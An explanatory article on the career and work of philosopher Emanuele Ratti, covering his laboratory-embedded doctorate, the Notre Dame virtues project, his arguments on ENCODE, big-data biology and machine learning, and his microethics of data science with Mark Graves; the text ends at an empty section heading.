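# Emanuele Ratti: career and work, from philosophy of biology to the ethics of data science

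## Training and posts, from Milan to Bristol

Emanuele Ratti is a philosopher of science and technology at the University of Bristol. Philosophers of science study how scientists reason, including what they accept as evidence, what makes an explanation good, and where their conclusions rest on judgement as well as data. Ratti started with molecular biology and later took up machine learning, which means fitting a model to data so that it can classify or predict new cases. He also writes on the ethics of the people who build such models, relying heavily on the idea of virtue. A virtue is a stable, practised trait of character, such as honesty, that makes someone good at living or at a shared practice. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who placed each virtue between two failings. In an example from the University of Notre Dame, where Ratti later worked, courage lies between cowardice and recklessness.

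### A philosophy doctorate among cancer researchers

Ratti studied philosophy at the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore in Milan from 2004 to 2009, earning a BA and an MPhil. He then did a research master's in the philosophy of information at the University of Hertfordshire in 2010–2011, under Luciano Floridi. He returned to Milan for a doctorate from 2012 to 2016, according to his September 2021 curriculum vitae.

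The title page of Ratti's thesis, *The Context of Discovery of Data-Driven Biology* (2015), lists both the European School of Molecular Medicine (SEMM) and the University of Milan. The European Institute of Oncology, a cancer hospital and research centre, set up SEMM as a graduate school with a neighbouring cancer institute. SEMM already trained doctoral students in molecular oncology and computational biology when the philosopher Giovanni Boniolo persuaded its scientific directors to add a doctorate in philosophy, "Foundations of the Life Sciences and their Ethical Consequences". On his University of Bristol page, Ratti calls this the first graduate programme anywhere to systematically place philosophers in biomedical laboratories.

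The programme ran from 2006 to 2015, and Boniolo and Campaner (2020) give a first-hand account of it in *Life Sciences for Philosophers and Philosophy for Life Scientists*. Students spent half of their first year in three laboratories, learning the techniques of each, and half of their second year in one laboratory of their choice. They also took about 250 hours of classes a year, in subjects such as logic, bioethics and statistics, and sat in on the school's courses for biologists. Each student had a philosophical supervisor and an adviser in a laboratory or the hospital. They spent most of the last two years on their theses. Boniolo wanted to avoid training philosophers who knew science only from invented or outdated examples.

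Boniolo and Campaner report that about 300 people applied and about 30 enrolled. Of the 24 who finished, 23 had jobs in universities or companies when the article appeared. Those are good figures for a philosophy doctorate, but Boniolo was reporting on a programme he had run, and a school that accepts one applicant in ten may well place its graduates regardless of what it teaches them. He and Campaner also concede that the money, the facilities and the willing scientists made conditions unusually favourable.

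Ratti's training followed the plan closely. From January to May 2012 he worked in Diego Pasini's group, which studied epigenetics (changes in gene activity that don't alter the DNA sequence) in stem cells and tumour formation. There he learned to extract DNA, copy chosen stretches of it with the polymerase chain reaction, and introduce foreign DNA into cells. From May to October he practised the same procedures, along with tests of protein expression, in Marina Mapelli's group, which studied cells that divide into two different daughter cells. In October he moved to Francesca Ciccarelli's laboratory, where the work was computational, and stayed until September 2013.

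Ciccarelli's group was preparing version 4.0 of the Network of Cancer Genes, a database of genes implicated in cancer. Ratti analysed data from studies that had sequenced tumours' whole genomes or only their exomes, the portions that code for proteins. He is the fourth named author of the 2014 paper that presented the database. He describes his bench work as training in basic procedures, so it would be a stretch to call him a former biologist. In his year with Ciccarelli he did more, contributing to a resource for other scientists and handling the kind of data that his thesis is about. In the acknowledgements he thanks Ciccarelli for teaching him about genomics "and on science in general".

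He spent the academic year 2013–2014 at the University of Pennsylvania with the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who became an additional thesis supervisor alongside Boniolo and Marco Nathan. In the thesis, Ratti examines whether biologists who start from very large data sets make discoveries differently from traditional molecular biologists. Two fellow members of the Milan programme, who both became his co-authors, also shaped his direction. Federico Boem introduced him to the philosophy of biology, and Pierre-Luc Germain was, in Ratti's words, "more a mentor than a colleague".

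### Notre Dame and the character of scientists

In January 2016 Ratti moved to the University of Notre Dame in Indiana as a postdoctoral researcher on the project "Developing Virtues in the Practice of Science". The funder, Templeton Religion Trust, lists a grant of $3,114,507 and an end date of June 2019. The theologian Celia Deane-Drummond led the project with the psychologist Darcia Narvaez and Thomas Stapleford of the university's Program of Liberal Studies.

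The team wanted to know how daily laboratory work affects the people who do it. The project's page at the University of Notre Dame defined virtues as dispositions of thought, behaviour and emotion to act in ways that advance the good of the individual and of a community. Researchers ran surveys and observed biology laboratories at Notre Dame and at Durham in England, and did a smaller study of musical ensembles for contrast. Ratti worked on the historical and philosophical side. According to a short Social Trends Institute biography from those years, he was to compile a list of the virtues that historians and philosophers of science have valued, above all in experimental biology, and to work out how such traits might help scientists gain knowledge.

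Much of the thinking around the project drew on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that a practice is a cooperative activity with goods of its own. A biologist can earn a salary or a prize in many ways, some of them dishonest, but only someone who does biology well can have the satisfaction of a well-made experiment and the understanding that comes from it. MacIntyre called goods of the second kind internal to the practice, and he took virtues to be the qualities people need to reach them.

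Stapleford and Daniel Hicks applied this idea to science. Nyrup (2023), in *Review of Emanuele Ratti and Thomas A. Stapleford's Science, Technology, and Virtues*, shows the benefit through a dispute in development economics. Economists disagree about whether a rigorous study should establish its result as firmly as possible for the people in it or produce a result that carries over to other places. On Stapleford and Hicks's reading, this seemingly technical dispute is partly an ethical one about which goods the discipline should pursue, understanding or action.

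On the project's blog, Ratti discussed whether a good scientist has to be a good person. The philosophers Milena Ivanova and Cedric Paternotte had argued that virtue is unnecessary for success in science, using Louis Pasteur as their example. Pasteur publicly dismissed the experiments in favour of spontaneous generation, the theory that life can arise without a parent organism, while his private notebooks held evidence that supported it. He was nevertheless right to reject the theory. In *Unity of Virtues and the Practice of Science* (2017), Ratti replied that the argument assumes a person with one vice can have no virtues. He pointed to James Watson and Francis Crick, who used Rosalind Franklin's data without permission but were open-minded enough to take up a suggestion from an outsider, the physicist George Gamow, to treat the link between DNA and amino acids as a code. Gamow's particular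 solution failed, but the approach guided later work. Ratti's reply establishes that a scientist can have both virtues and vices, but it doesn't rule out the more uncomfortable possibility that Pasteur's vice helped him succeed.

Ratti made a more constructive case for social virtues in *The Virtue of Justice and the Practice of Science* (2016), which applied Thomas Aquinas's idea of justice, giving others what one owes them, to American archaeology in the 1970s and 1980s. Feminist archaeologists had questioned the assumption that men hunted and women gathered. Once colleagues took them seriously, the field had rival explanations of largely the same data. Some researchers, for example, interpreted traces of acorn milling at Californian sites as a sign that the sexes had shared much of their work. Ratti concluded that a fairer community allows more theories to develop, though he conceded that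 more theories are not necessarily better ones. The history fits his claim, but it would fit equally well if the cause had been new people in the field rather than a change in anyone's character.

Two posts from late 2017 concern values, a subject that became central to his later work. In *Science and Values*, Ratti set out the position of the philosopher Heather Douglas. A value plays a direct role when it is a reason to accept a claim, and Douglas rules this out when scientists weigh evidence. It plays an indirect role when it determines how much uncertainty a scientist should tolerate. For example, wrongly calling a substance safe is a worse mistake if it might poison children and not only plants, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence first. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, and dealing with it requires judging how bad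 each error would be.

A month later, again on the University of Notre Dame project's site, Ratti discussed the philosopher Kevin Elliott's doubts about whether anyone can draw Douglas's distinction. If the distinction is logical, so that values never count as evidence, data still support a hypothesis only against background assumptions, and values influence the choice of those assumptions, as Helen Longino had pointed out. If the distinction is between believing a claim and accepting it as a basis for action, belief and action may be too closely tied for that. Elliott also doubted that scientists can reconstruct their own reasoning well enough to check which role a value played. Ratti thought this last difficulty affected a good part of the philosophy of science, and he concluded that the distinction was controversial. He returned to the problem some years later with Federica Russo, in connection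 with machine learning.

Ratti's most developed work from his postdoctoral years is *Docility as a Primary Virtue in Scientific Research* (2018), which he wrote with Nathaniel Warne, Dori Beeler and Louise Bezuidenhout, who later worked with him on data ethics. They use "docility" in its medieval sense of openness to being taught, rather than its modern sense of submissiveness, and stress that it includes critically examining what one is taught. They chose this virtue because earlier lists of scientific virtues described a lone investigator, whereas scientists work in groups and learn much of their skill from one another's example.

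Bezuidenhout and colleagues describe a mismatch in how universities train scientists. In the classroom, students meet conflicting findings and learn to question published data. In undergraduate practicals, they follow protocols that staff have already tested, and those who follow the steps most exactly get the best marks. A student can therefore arrive in a research laboratory sceptical about other people's papers but unused to asking why solution A goes into solution B. The four suggest that this gap contributes to the reproducibility crisis, the discovery that many published results do not hold up when others repeat the work. This link is a hypothesis, because they do not measure docility or its effects. Their point about rules is better supported. They borrow a classroom game from the sociologist Harry Collins in which students misread an instruction in as many defensible ways as they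 can, and so discover that no set of rules can fully specify how to apply it. Codes of research ethics have the same limitation, so the four also recommend learning from good examples.

In April 2018 Ratti and Stapleford held a three-day workshop at Notre Dame on virtues in the study of science and technology. They then edited *Science, Technology, and Virtues* (Oxford University Press, 2021), a collection of fourteen essays on the same theme. Ratti's chapter connects the French physicist Pierre Duhem with recent philosophy that explains knowledge through the character of the knower. Duhem held that when the evidence is compatible with several theories, scientists choose between them by "good sense". Nyrup found the volume an invaluable overview for anyone who wants to apply ideas of virtue to science, but thought the essays did not form a single conversation. Another reviewer complained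 that the introduction was "more a jump into the cold water than a systematic first step". The Notre Dame team admitted that the main questions of the overall project remained partly unresolved after three years, in the proceedings of its final conference.

### How data ethics entered his teaching

Ratti's courses date his turn towards the ethics of data and AI fairly exactly. His first course at Notre Dame, in autumn 2016, was Philosophy of the Life Sciences. In autumn 2018 he and Warne taught Science, Virtues and the Good Life. The virtues project had planned an undergraduate course from the start, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Researchers in new Notre Dame center awarded $3.1 million grant*. Neither course had data in its title, but in the summer of 2018 Ratti had sat in on a data science course by Mark Graves, who later became his most frequent co-author in ethics.

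In January 2019 he became a visiting assistant professor at Notre Dame's Reilly Center for Science, Technology, and Values, where he first taught Data and AI Ethics that spring, then again in the autumn and in spring 2020. The first AI ethics talk in Ratti's selected list is from September 2019. Its title includes "microethics", his name for ethics that examines the small technical choices of daily data work. He had been speaking about data science and machine learning in biology since 2017, so his philosophical interest in the field came about two years before his ethical interest.

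From July 2020 he held the post jointly with the university's Technology Ethics Center. He added a summer course on the ethics of technology and innovation. In the autumn he taught an online course on emerging weapons with Robert Latiff, a retired major general. Harvard offered him a fellowship the same year in Embedded EthiCS, its program for teaching ethics within computer science courses, but he declined it.

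### Linz and Bristol

In October 2020 Ratti joined the Institute of Philosophy and Scientific Method at Johannes Kepler University Linz, in Austria, as a university assistant, roughly an assistant professor without a path to tenure. He taught philosophy of science, philosophy of medicine, and a course on scientific responsibility and trust. In autumn 2021 he also taught open science and responsible research at an online summer school for data scientists run from Trieste. His appointment in Linz was planned to last until September 2026, the date given on the university's page, but he left in December 2022.

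Ratti most likely started at the University of Bristol in January 2023. The university's research portal gives no date of appointment, but it lists him as leading projects there from 1 January. In August 2025 his staff page still listed him as Lecturer in Philosophy of Science and Artificial Intelligence. In 2026 his title is Senior Lecturer.

His two early projects at Bristol were in medicine. One, with Graves, was on auditing medical AI for its ethical effects. Ratti lists IBM and Notre Dame as its funders on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. The other, which runs to the end of 2026, brings regulators, developers and health professionals together to evaluate medical software. In 2026 he and his Bristol colleague James Ladyman won £1.1 million from the Arts and Humanities Research Council to study how AI is affecting prediction, explanation and understanding in chemistry. Their plans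 include interviewing chemists and observing them at work, according to the University of Bristol's *AHRC Research Grant* notice.

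## Molecular biology, big data and the arrival of machine learning

### ENCODE and the two senses of "function"

In September 2012 the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), a consortium with 442 members and a budget of about $288 million, published 30 papers at once on the human genome. It mainly claimed that it could assign "biochemical functions" to 80% of the genome. Protein-coding sequences make up little more than 1% of our DNA, and biologists had long called most of the rest junk. Newspapers announced that junk DNA was finished. Many evolutionary biologists were angry, since by most estimates natural selection visibly preserves between 3% and 9% of the genome.

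ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encodes a product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or shows a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a protein binding to it. Critics replied that this was the wrong sense of "function" and preferred the "selected effect" sense, in which a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to keep it. In this sense, the heart's function is to pump blood, because that is why animals have hearts. In the "causal role" sense, which the critics attributed to ENCODE, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. Dan Graur and colleagues complained that this definition is far too broad, since it would also count making sounds and adding 300 grams to a person's weight as functions of the heart.

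In *Junk or functional DNA?*, Germain, Ratti and Boem (2014) defended ENCODE against this charge. They argued that selected effects presuppose causal roles, because one can't know what a trait was selected for without knowing what it did for the ancestors that had it. Selection is a useful guide to which roles matter, but an imperfect one for medicine, because a genetic variant that affects disease in old age or a patient's reaction to a drug may have made no difference to how many children its carriers had.

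Germain and colleagues answered the remaining problem, that of the noisy, heavy heart, by describing research in two steps. Biologists first record what a piece of DNA or a protein does, concentrating on kinds of activity that have often turned out to matter. They then pick a phenomenon and ask what the activity contributes to it. For example, the protein made by the gene SF3B1 binds to RNA and to other proteins. Knowing this helped biologists to see its role in splicing, the removal of unneeded stretches from RNA, and they have since linked mutations in the gene to faulty splicing in cancer. On this reading, ENCODE had carried out the first step for the whole genome, and the 80% figure meant that most DNA has relevant activities and is "very likely" to have a role in something that biomedical researchers want to explain.

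The three conceded that technical criticisms might reduce the figure to 50–60%, and that most of the genome could still be junk in the evolutionary sense. But they rejected the "onion test", a popular argument for junk DNA that asks why an onion would need a genome about five times larger than ours. They replied that a badly organised company might be able to do the same work with half its staff, but it doesn't follow that half the staff are doing nothing now.

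Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014) made the main objection in *Distinguishing between "function" and "effect" in genome biology*: every structure in the genome has effects, but only some of those effects deserve to be called functions. A blog post, *A defense of ENCODE?* (2015), made the point more rudely. Whatever a piece of DNA does, someone can name a phenomenon to which it contributes. Germain and colleagues had tried to block this objection by pointing to the countless known cases in which a stretch of DNA made a difference because a protein bound to it or because the cell transcribed it into RNA. But researchers mostly found those cases in regions they already had reason to study, and the success rate there may be a poor guide to the other billions of letters. A link with disease doesn't settle the matter either, because a mutation in useless DNA can do harm by creating something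 new. Germain and colleagues themselves cited an experiment in which researchers deleted two very long non-coding regions from mice and found no relevant change. They made a good case that medicine needs the causal-role sense of function, but they were more cautious about the figure itself and called the claim about most of the genome only "not implausible".

### Whether big data removes the need for hypotheses

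Studies that compare the genomes of sick and healthy people produce many statistical associations, a large number of them false, and researchers can use ENCODE's map to decide which to investigate first. Ratti generalised this idea in his doctoral thesis, which took up a dispute among cancer biologists. Robert Weinberg argued in *Nature* in 2010 that hypotheses should come first, and Todd Golub replied that data should. Some of Weinberg's allies thought data-driven biology was not properly scientific.

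Ratti argued in *Big Data Biology* (2015) that big data research in biology does use hypotheses, but starts with a great many and discards most of them. Philosophers call this eliminative inference. Background knowledge first supplies a limited set of rival hypotheses, and further evidence then rules them out until one or a few remain.

Cancer genomics is an example of this. Researchers sequence the DNA of many tumours and look for mutations that the patients' healthy cells lack. They already believe that some mutations drive cancer while others are harmless passengers, so they treat each mutated gene as a candidate driver. They then remove the genes that have no more mutations than chance would produce, allowing for the fact that very long genes collect more mutations. Next they check the remaining candidates against databases of known gene functions. Finally, they alter a handful of these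 genes in cells in the laboratory and see whether the cells behave more like cancer. Ratti added that a second group of studies is exploratory. In these, researchers search existing data for general patterns, for example across several types of tumour, which other researchers can use to decide which candidates deserve attention.

If that is right, data-driven and traditional biologists reason in much the same way, and it is less clear why they disagreed. Ratti concluded in the thesis that they differ over what makes a result good. Traditional molecular biologists value depth, meaning a detailed account of one process, while data-driven biologists value generality.

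A familiar weakness of eliminative inference is that it can find the right answer only if that answer is among the initial candidates. A search through mutated genes, for example, will miss the main cause of a tumour if that cause is a change in how cells package their DNA. Ratti later identified a different problem in his own account. In 2015 he had treated the final laboratory tests as part of the search for mechanisms. In 2019, writing with Ezequiel López-Rubio, he said that he had not been specific enough about how much such tests explain. Showing that a gene contributes to cancer is only part of the explanation, because a list of contributing genes does not describe how they produce a tumour together.

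### Models as descriptions and as guides to experiments

Molecular biologists usually explain a phenomenon by giving a mechanistic model, a description of the parts and activities that together produce it. Philosophers had mostly asked what makes such a model a good explanation. In *'Models of' and 'Models for'*, published online in 2018, Ratti asked how biologists also use these models to develop new experimental techniques. He took the two terms from the historian and philosopher Evelyn Fox Keller. Biologists can use the same model as a "model of", to represent and explain a phenomenon, and as a "model for", to find ways of manipulating something else.

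CRISPR is the best-known case. Microbiologists worked out how some bacteria store fragments of DNA from invading viruses, copy the fragments into RNA, and use that RNA to guide a cutting protein to the same virus when it returns. As a "model of", this explains bacterial immunity. Few people outside microbiology would have cared if others had not seen that they could edit the genes of almost any organism by giving the cutting protein a different guide.

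Ratti's main example is older work on another bacterial defence, for which Werner Arber, Hamilton Smith and Daniel Nathans shared a Nobel Prize in 1978. In this defence, one enzyme cuts foreign DNA at particular sequences and a second protects the cell's own DNA from the first. Arber proposed the scheme in the 1960s without having isolated either enzyme, and the first cutting enzyme he found did not cut at specific sequences. In 1970 Smith purified one that did. Smith was filling a gap in an explanation, but Nathans was interested in a tumour virus called SV40. After Smith wrote to him about the enzyme, Nathans and a student, Kathleen Danna, tried such enzymes on the virus's DNA and found that they cut it into fragments. Nathans used the technique to make the first physical map of a viral genome.

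In 1971 the model was still a poor explanation by philosophers' usual standards, since nobody had yet isolated the protective enzyme, but it was already an excellent guide to experiments. Ratti concluded that explaining and guiding experiments require different virtues in a model, and that the scientist's interests determine which of the two a model is used for.

One could object that Nathans borrowed an enzyme rather than a model, because Arber's scheme had been available for years and the technique arrived within about a year of Smith's purified protein. Ratti can reply that Nathans had no reason to try the enzyme on a virus until he knew what it would do, and Nathans did credit Arber with first suggesting the use. But this reply makes the model's accuracy more important than the contrast suggests, since Nathans could ignore the missing half of the explanation only because the half he used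 was true.

### Prediction at the expense of explanation

By 2018 much of the analysis in genomics relied on machine learning, and Ratti began to ask how this affected mechanistic explanation. That year he wrote a conference paper, *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, with López-Rubio, who held posts in both computer science and philosophy in Spain. They claimed that the better machine learning gets at modelling complex data, the less biologists can explain mechanistically. They developed the argument a year later, with López-Rubio as first author.

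In *Data Science and Molecular Biology*, López-Rubio and Ratti argued that a mechanistic model explains only if biologists can use it. They must be able to treat it as a recipe, changing one part and working out what should happen to the rest. This is possible when the model has a few parts, but when it has thousands, nobody can tell which part acts on which, and the model remains a list of parts that might be involved.

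The second half concerns statistics. The expected squared error of a model's predictions has three parts:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Nothing can be done about the irreducible error. Bias is error from a model being too simple, and variance is error from its being too sensitive to the particular data used to build it. López-Rubio and Ratti illustrate this with a forecast of tomorrow's temperature everywhere on Earth. A single global average has high bias and will be badly wrong at the poles. Dividing the surface into 510 patches and averaging the weather stations in each will do better. With 510,000 patches the bias is lower still, but each patch has so few stations that one odd reading can spoil its forecast. More data reduces the variance of a complex model. Complex models with many variables therefore tend to predict best, but they are also the hardest for people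 to turn into explanations.

To see whether this happens in practice, the two examined 43 publications from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American project that ran from 2005 to 2016. None gave a full mechanistic explanation of the cancer it studied. Of the 31 main papers, 15 sketched possible mechanisms, but only for a few of the genes the analysis had picked out. Ten others placed mutated genes within known biological pathways, and the remaining six only described the mutations. The results were useful in other ways, for instance for sorting tumours into groups by their mutations, which can help with diagnosis even if nobody knows how the mutations cause the disease.

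The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because the project's purpose was to build an atlas, and its members might have left the study of mechanisms to others whatever methods they used. The statistical argument also has a gap. More tumours reduce variance, but more variables per tumour generally increase it, and only the variables make a model hard to understand. López-Rubio and Ratti say that the numbers of tumours and variables usually grow together, which is true in genomics but not always in machine learning.

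A more basic objection is that the explanation might be there in the data even if no human can follow it. They answered that explanations are products of someone's understanding, so there is no explanation if no "cognitive agents" can produce it. This answer makes the trade-off depend on who is explaining. They had human memory and attention in mind, and an AI system that can track thousands of interacting parts might not face the same limit. Biologists would then have to decide whether to accept an explanation that only a machine can use.

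### What machine learning can discover

In 2020 Ratti examined the claim that machine learning would transform scientific knowledge. His article *What Kind of Novelties Can Machine Learning Possibly Generate?* distinguishes three levels of novelty in molecular biology and genomics. At the lowest level, an algorithm's output suggests adding a new model to an existing family, such as one more gene that contributes to cancer in a familiar way. At the second, the output shows that biologists need to revise the family itself. At the third, it changes the basic concepts they use to describe phenomena. Ratti argued that machine learning in this field produces novelty only at the lowest level.

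His reasons come from how the algorithms work. In supervised learning, people label the training examples using existing biological concepts. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm forms its own groups, but biologists use the same concepts to interpret them. He thought this ruled out the third level. The second is possible in principle but not in practice, because biologists judge whether a surprising output is reliable by comparing it with existing theory, and an output that contradicts the theory looks like a mistake.

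The philosopher Heather Champion replied directly in *Strong Novelty Regained*, denying that using old concepts to build a model prevents it from leading to new ones. One of Champion's cases is predicting where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. The labels record only whether a place had an aftershock, which nobody disputes, and leave open how aftershocks are related to the main shock. Champion also thinks conceptual change is too narrow a test, since a result can greatly affect science by surprising researchers or revealing something they had not thought to look for.

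The aftershock case is a good answer to the argument from labels. Ratti's argument about the second level has a different weakness. Biologists can test a surprising output at the bench, so they don't have to judge it by theory alone. Ratti's own earlier work describes cancer researchers doing this in the last step of eliminative inference.

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented at the end of 2020, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But it learned from structures that experimenters had already solved, and it didn't change the concept of a protein structure. By Ratti's standard, it is therefore not a counterexample to his 2020 claim, though it shows that a result can transform a field without reaching his third level. Systems based on large language models are a bigger problem for the claim. They can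 read the literature, propose hypotheses in plain language and criticise existing concepts, so an argument about labels and clusters doesn't apply to them. The claim is still a reasonable description of the classifiers and clustering methods that genomics was using at the time, but it is not a good guide to what AI can contribute to biology now.

In a companion chapter from that year, Ratti argued that machine learning could not be the basis of an automated science. He wrote that every stage of a genomic analysis requires someone to draw on context and tacit knowledge to make a decision that a computer cannot make. AI agents now make many such decisions without help, so his argument now depends on whether they make them well.

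### Theory and control

Ratti kept working on these questions after he began publishing on ethics. With Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini he wrote *Machine Learning and Theory Ladenness* (2024), which *Synthese* published in February 2026. Philosophers call an observation or method theory-laden when it depends on theoretical assumptions. The three argue that engineers can build a machine learning model with relatively little theory, by which they mean knowledge of a particular science such as biology, but that scientists need this knowledge to apply the model to a real problem or interpret its results. They therefore consider two earlier views too simple, one that machine learning frees science from theory and the other, held by Ratti and others in 2020, that it requires a great deal of knowledge of the field.

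This view is more moderate than Ratti's earlier one, and some would say too moderate. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning is a formal method of induction and that no induction can begin without conceptual or theoretical resources. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because an engineer who chooses a type of neural network is making assumptions about what patterns to expect, but those assumptions need not come from biology.

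Ratti's most recent paper in this line, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), a preprint first posted in August 2025, replies to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued that machine learning pushes human scientists out of the loop of science. The issue, in Ratti's terms, is "epistemic control". People want human oversight in medicine or law mainly for ethical and legal reasons, but in science they also want it because a badly designed tool can lead research astray.

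Ratti adapts two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing, from the philosophy of technology. There, a system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, and the tracing condition if one can follow its behaviour back to a person who understands it well enough to answer for it. Ratti uses these conditions to argue that Humphreys is too pessimistic, and offers a more nuanced account of how much control scientists keep.

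Ratti's own work with López-Rubio raises a difficulty for this reply. If the best predictive models are too complex for anyone to understand, it is not obvious who could satisfy the tracing condition. He could say that scientists need to understand why they chose a model, what data went into it and when it fails, but not every step inside it. That would be enough for a tool that sorts tumours, but less clearly enough for a system that also selects the next research question.

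## What data scientists are responsible for: the work with Graves, Bezuidenhout and Ferdman

In most of his work on ethics, Ratti argues that moral questions arise within the routine technical choices of data work, and that rules applied from outside miss many of them. For example, a data scientist who has consent for every record and complies with American and European privacy law may still decide, while cleaning the data, whose illnesses a hospital's software will be able to detect. Ratti's microethics is about such choices. The term comes from Paul Komesaroff, an Australian physician and philosopher who used it in the 1990s for the moral side of ordinary medical consultations. Ratti and Louise Bezuidenhout applied it to data science in 2020.

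Ratti's main partner in this work is Mark Graves, whose data science course he sat in on at Notre Dame in 2018. Graves has a doctorate in computer science and a master's degree in theology, and has developed AI for drug and healthcare companies. In an undated essay, *Mark Graves on Auditing Medical AI*, Graves describes data scientists who have only a broad principle such as "do no harm" to guide them as they make detailed technical decisions that could affect the health of millions of patients.

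### Moral attention

By 2021 companies and governments had published dozens of lists of principles for AI, and practitioners often could not tell what the principles required of them. The usual remedy was to make the principles more precise. In *Cultivating Moral Attention* (2021), Ratti and Graves object that this turns principles into rules. Following the philosophers Matt Zwolinski and David Schmidtz, they hold that once people know a rule applies, they have nothing left to consider, whereas they must weigh a principle against other considerations and take responsibility for weighing it well. Ratti and Graves think a rulebook would relieve data scientists of that responsibility, and that nobody could write a complete one, because data scientists are often the first to try a method in a new setting.

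Ratti and Graves also cite evidence that codes of ethics do little by themselves. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from working life. Asking some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, made no observable difference to their answers. But reading a code once is a weak intervention, and Ratti and Graves did not test their own remedy in a similar way.

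They propose training data scientists in moral attention, the ability to notice that a technical choice matters morally. They think people learn it as they learn a skill such as programming, by practising on real tasks with someone more experienced who can explain the reasons for each choice. They don't call it a full virtue, since someone can notice a problem and do nothing about it, but virtues such as honesty and justice can't guide a person who hasn't noticed that there is anything to decide. Ratti and Graves admit that the analogy with skill has a gap. A beginner can easily find an expert programmer to learn from, but the two know of no tradition of data scientists who teach ethics as part of the technical work.

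Almost any decision affects somebody, so a data scientist also needs a way to tell which effects are important. Ratti and Graves use the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum for this. A capability is something a person is really free to do or be. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the person fasting has the capability to eat. Resources alone do not give people capabilities. A bicycle lets someone in the Netherlands get about on cycle paths and see friends, but it is of little use in a desert. Cycle paths are a conversion factor, a condition that lets people turn a resource into a capability. Personal abilities and social norms are also conversion factors.

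Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation with other people and control over one's environment. The 2021 paper uses the list only to prompt data scientists to ask whether each technical step could affect one of the ten. They must then judge for themselves whether the effect is good or bad. This lets Ratti and Graves avoid the charge of paternalism that critics bring against Nussbaum. Their method is closer to a checklist than their criticism of rules suggests, though its questions don't have yes-or-no answers.

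### From a technical choice to a harm

Ratti and Graves divide a data project into seven stages: defining the problem, acquiring data, understanding and preparing the data, building a model, validating it, putting it to use, and evaluating the feedback. The first choices are the easiest to recognise as moral. A team that looks for patients with high medical costs may want to treat them better or to spend less on them, and much of the programming would be the same. In later stages, for example, analysts who sort patients into bands by body mass index may predict diabetes less accurately if they use the same bands for both sexes and all ethnic groups. When they compress many variables into a few, they may lose the information that some patients have trouble reaching a clinic.

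The paper focuses on data preparation, which ethicists had largely ignored. In its main example, a team searches a health system's electronic records for social conditions that affect patients with diabetes or heart disease. Suppose 80% of the records export cleanly and the other 20% are scans or faxes, which software must convert into text. The conversion is slow and leaves gaps and mistakes, so a team with a deadline would sensibly start with the clean records.

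But the scans may come mainly from small clinics in poor neighbourhoods. If the team never returns to them, it will build its model from patients whose clinics could afford better systems. The model may then fail to identify people in the poor neighbourhoods who need help, and the health system will offer them less care. They will therefore also have fewer records in the next set of data. Their poor health can make it harder to keep up friendships or control their surroundings, so the harm spreads to other capabilities, even though nobody on the team has broken a privacy law or wished anyone ill.

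The example and its percentages are invented, but the practice is real. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), Ratti and Graves quote the developers of MEDomics, a system for organising health data for use in AI, who deliberately selected patients with the fullest and most continuous records. The quotation is not evidence that anyone suffered from this choice.

Gaps in the data raise a similar problem. Statisticians, following Donald Rubin, distinguish three cases:

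- Data are *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with the patients, as when a laboratory drops a tray of samples.
- Data are *missing at random*, despite the name, if other recorded variables account for the gaps. Analysts can then correct for them.
- Data are *missing not at random* if the gaps still depend on what the missing values would have shown, even after analysts allow for everything on record.

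Suppose researchers want to know whether better access to nutritious food helps people with diabetes, and they recruit patients who have regular blood sugar tests. Someone who can't get to a clinic for a test may also be unable to get to a shop that sells fresh food. The study would then leave out the people who most need the food. Ratti and Graves recommend checking, for instance, how long patients take to reach their doctor by public transport and how far they live from a large grocery. Researchers can't determine which kind of gap they have in their data by purely statistical methods, so they need to know something about the patients' lives.

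### Protecting the disadvantaged or protecting the data

Both examples could be read simply as lessons in good statistics, and Curzer and Epstein raised a similar objection in a 2022 commentary. They contrasted two aims, "protect the disadvantaged" and "protect the data", and argued that data scientists who pursue only the first and neglect good science can harm everyone affected by medicine, including the disadvantaged. They wrote that "ethical data scientists should strive for accurate data and scientifically sound data analysis". This includes finding errors that arise because researchers tend to neglect disadvantaged groups. Curzer and Epstein could therefore also tell the team to read the scans, but their reason would be that the sample would otherwise be wrong.

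In their reply, *Who Is a Good Data Scientist?* (2022), Graves and Ratti accept several of these points but deny that anyone can separate the ethics of data science from its epistemology, the question of what counts as knowledge. A case from Graves and Ratti's *Microethics for healthcare data science* (2021) helps to show why. When a team validates a model that searches for patients with heart disease, it has to balance two measures:

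precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose 100 patients have the disease. On a strict setting, the model picks out 60 people, of whom 57 are ill, so its precision is 95% and its recall is 57%. On a looser setting, it picks out 150 people, of whom 90 are ill, so its precision is 60% and its recall is 90%. The looser setting is better if the patients will get an effective early treatment, and the strict one may be better if they face expensive tests for a mild condition. A data scientist who is told only to be accurate can't choose between them, which is the problem of inductive risk again.

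Curzer and Epstein could grant this and still say that, once someone has decided which errors matter most, the data scientist's duty is to measure honestly. The two sides would then differ when the aims compete for resources. If a team has time either to convert the scans or to recheck the clean records, rechecking might improve the model's average accuracy more, because the clean records are four-fifths of the total. Converting the scans might do more for the patients the system serves worst. Graves and Ratti are right that "protect the data" doesn't settle this, because it doesn't specify whose data to protect first. But Curzer and Epstein's warning still applies to a team that cares so much about one group that it stops checking its results.

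### Teaching ethics with the technical work

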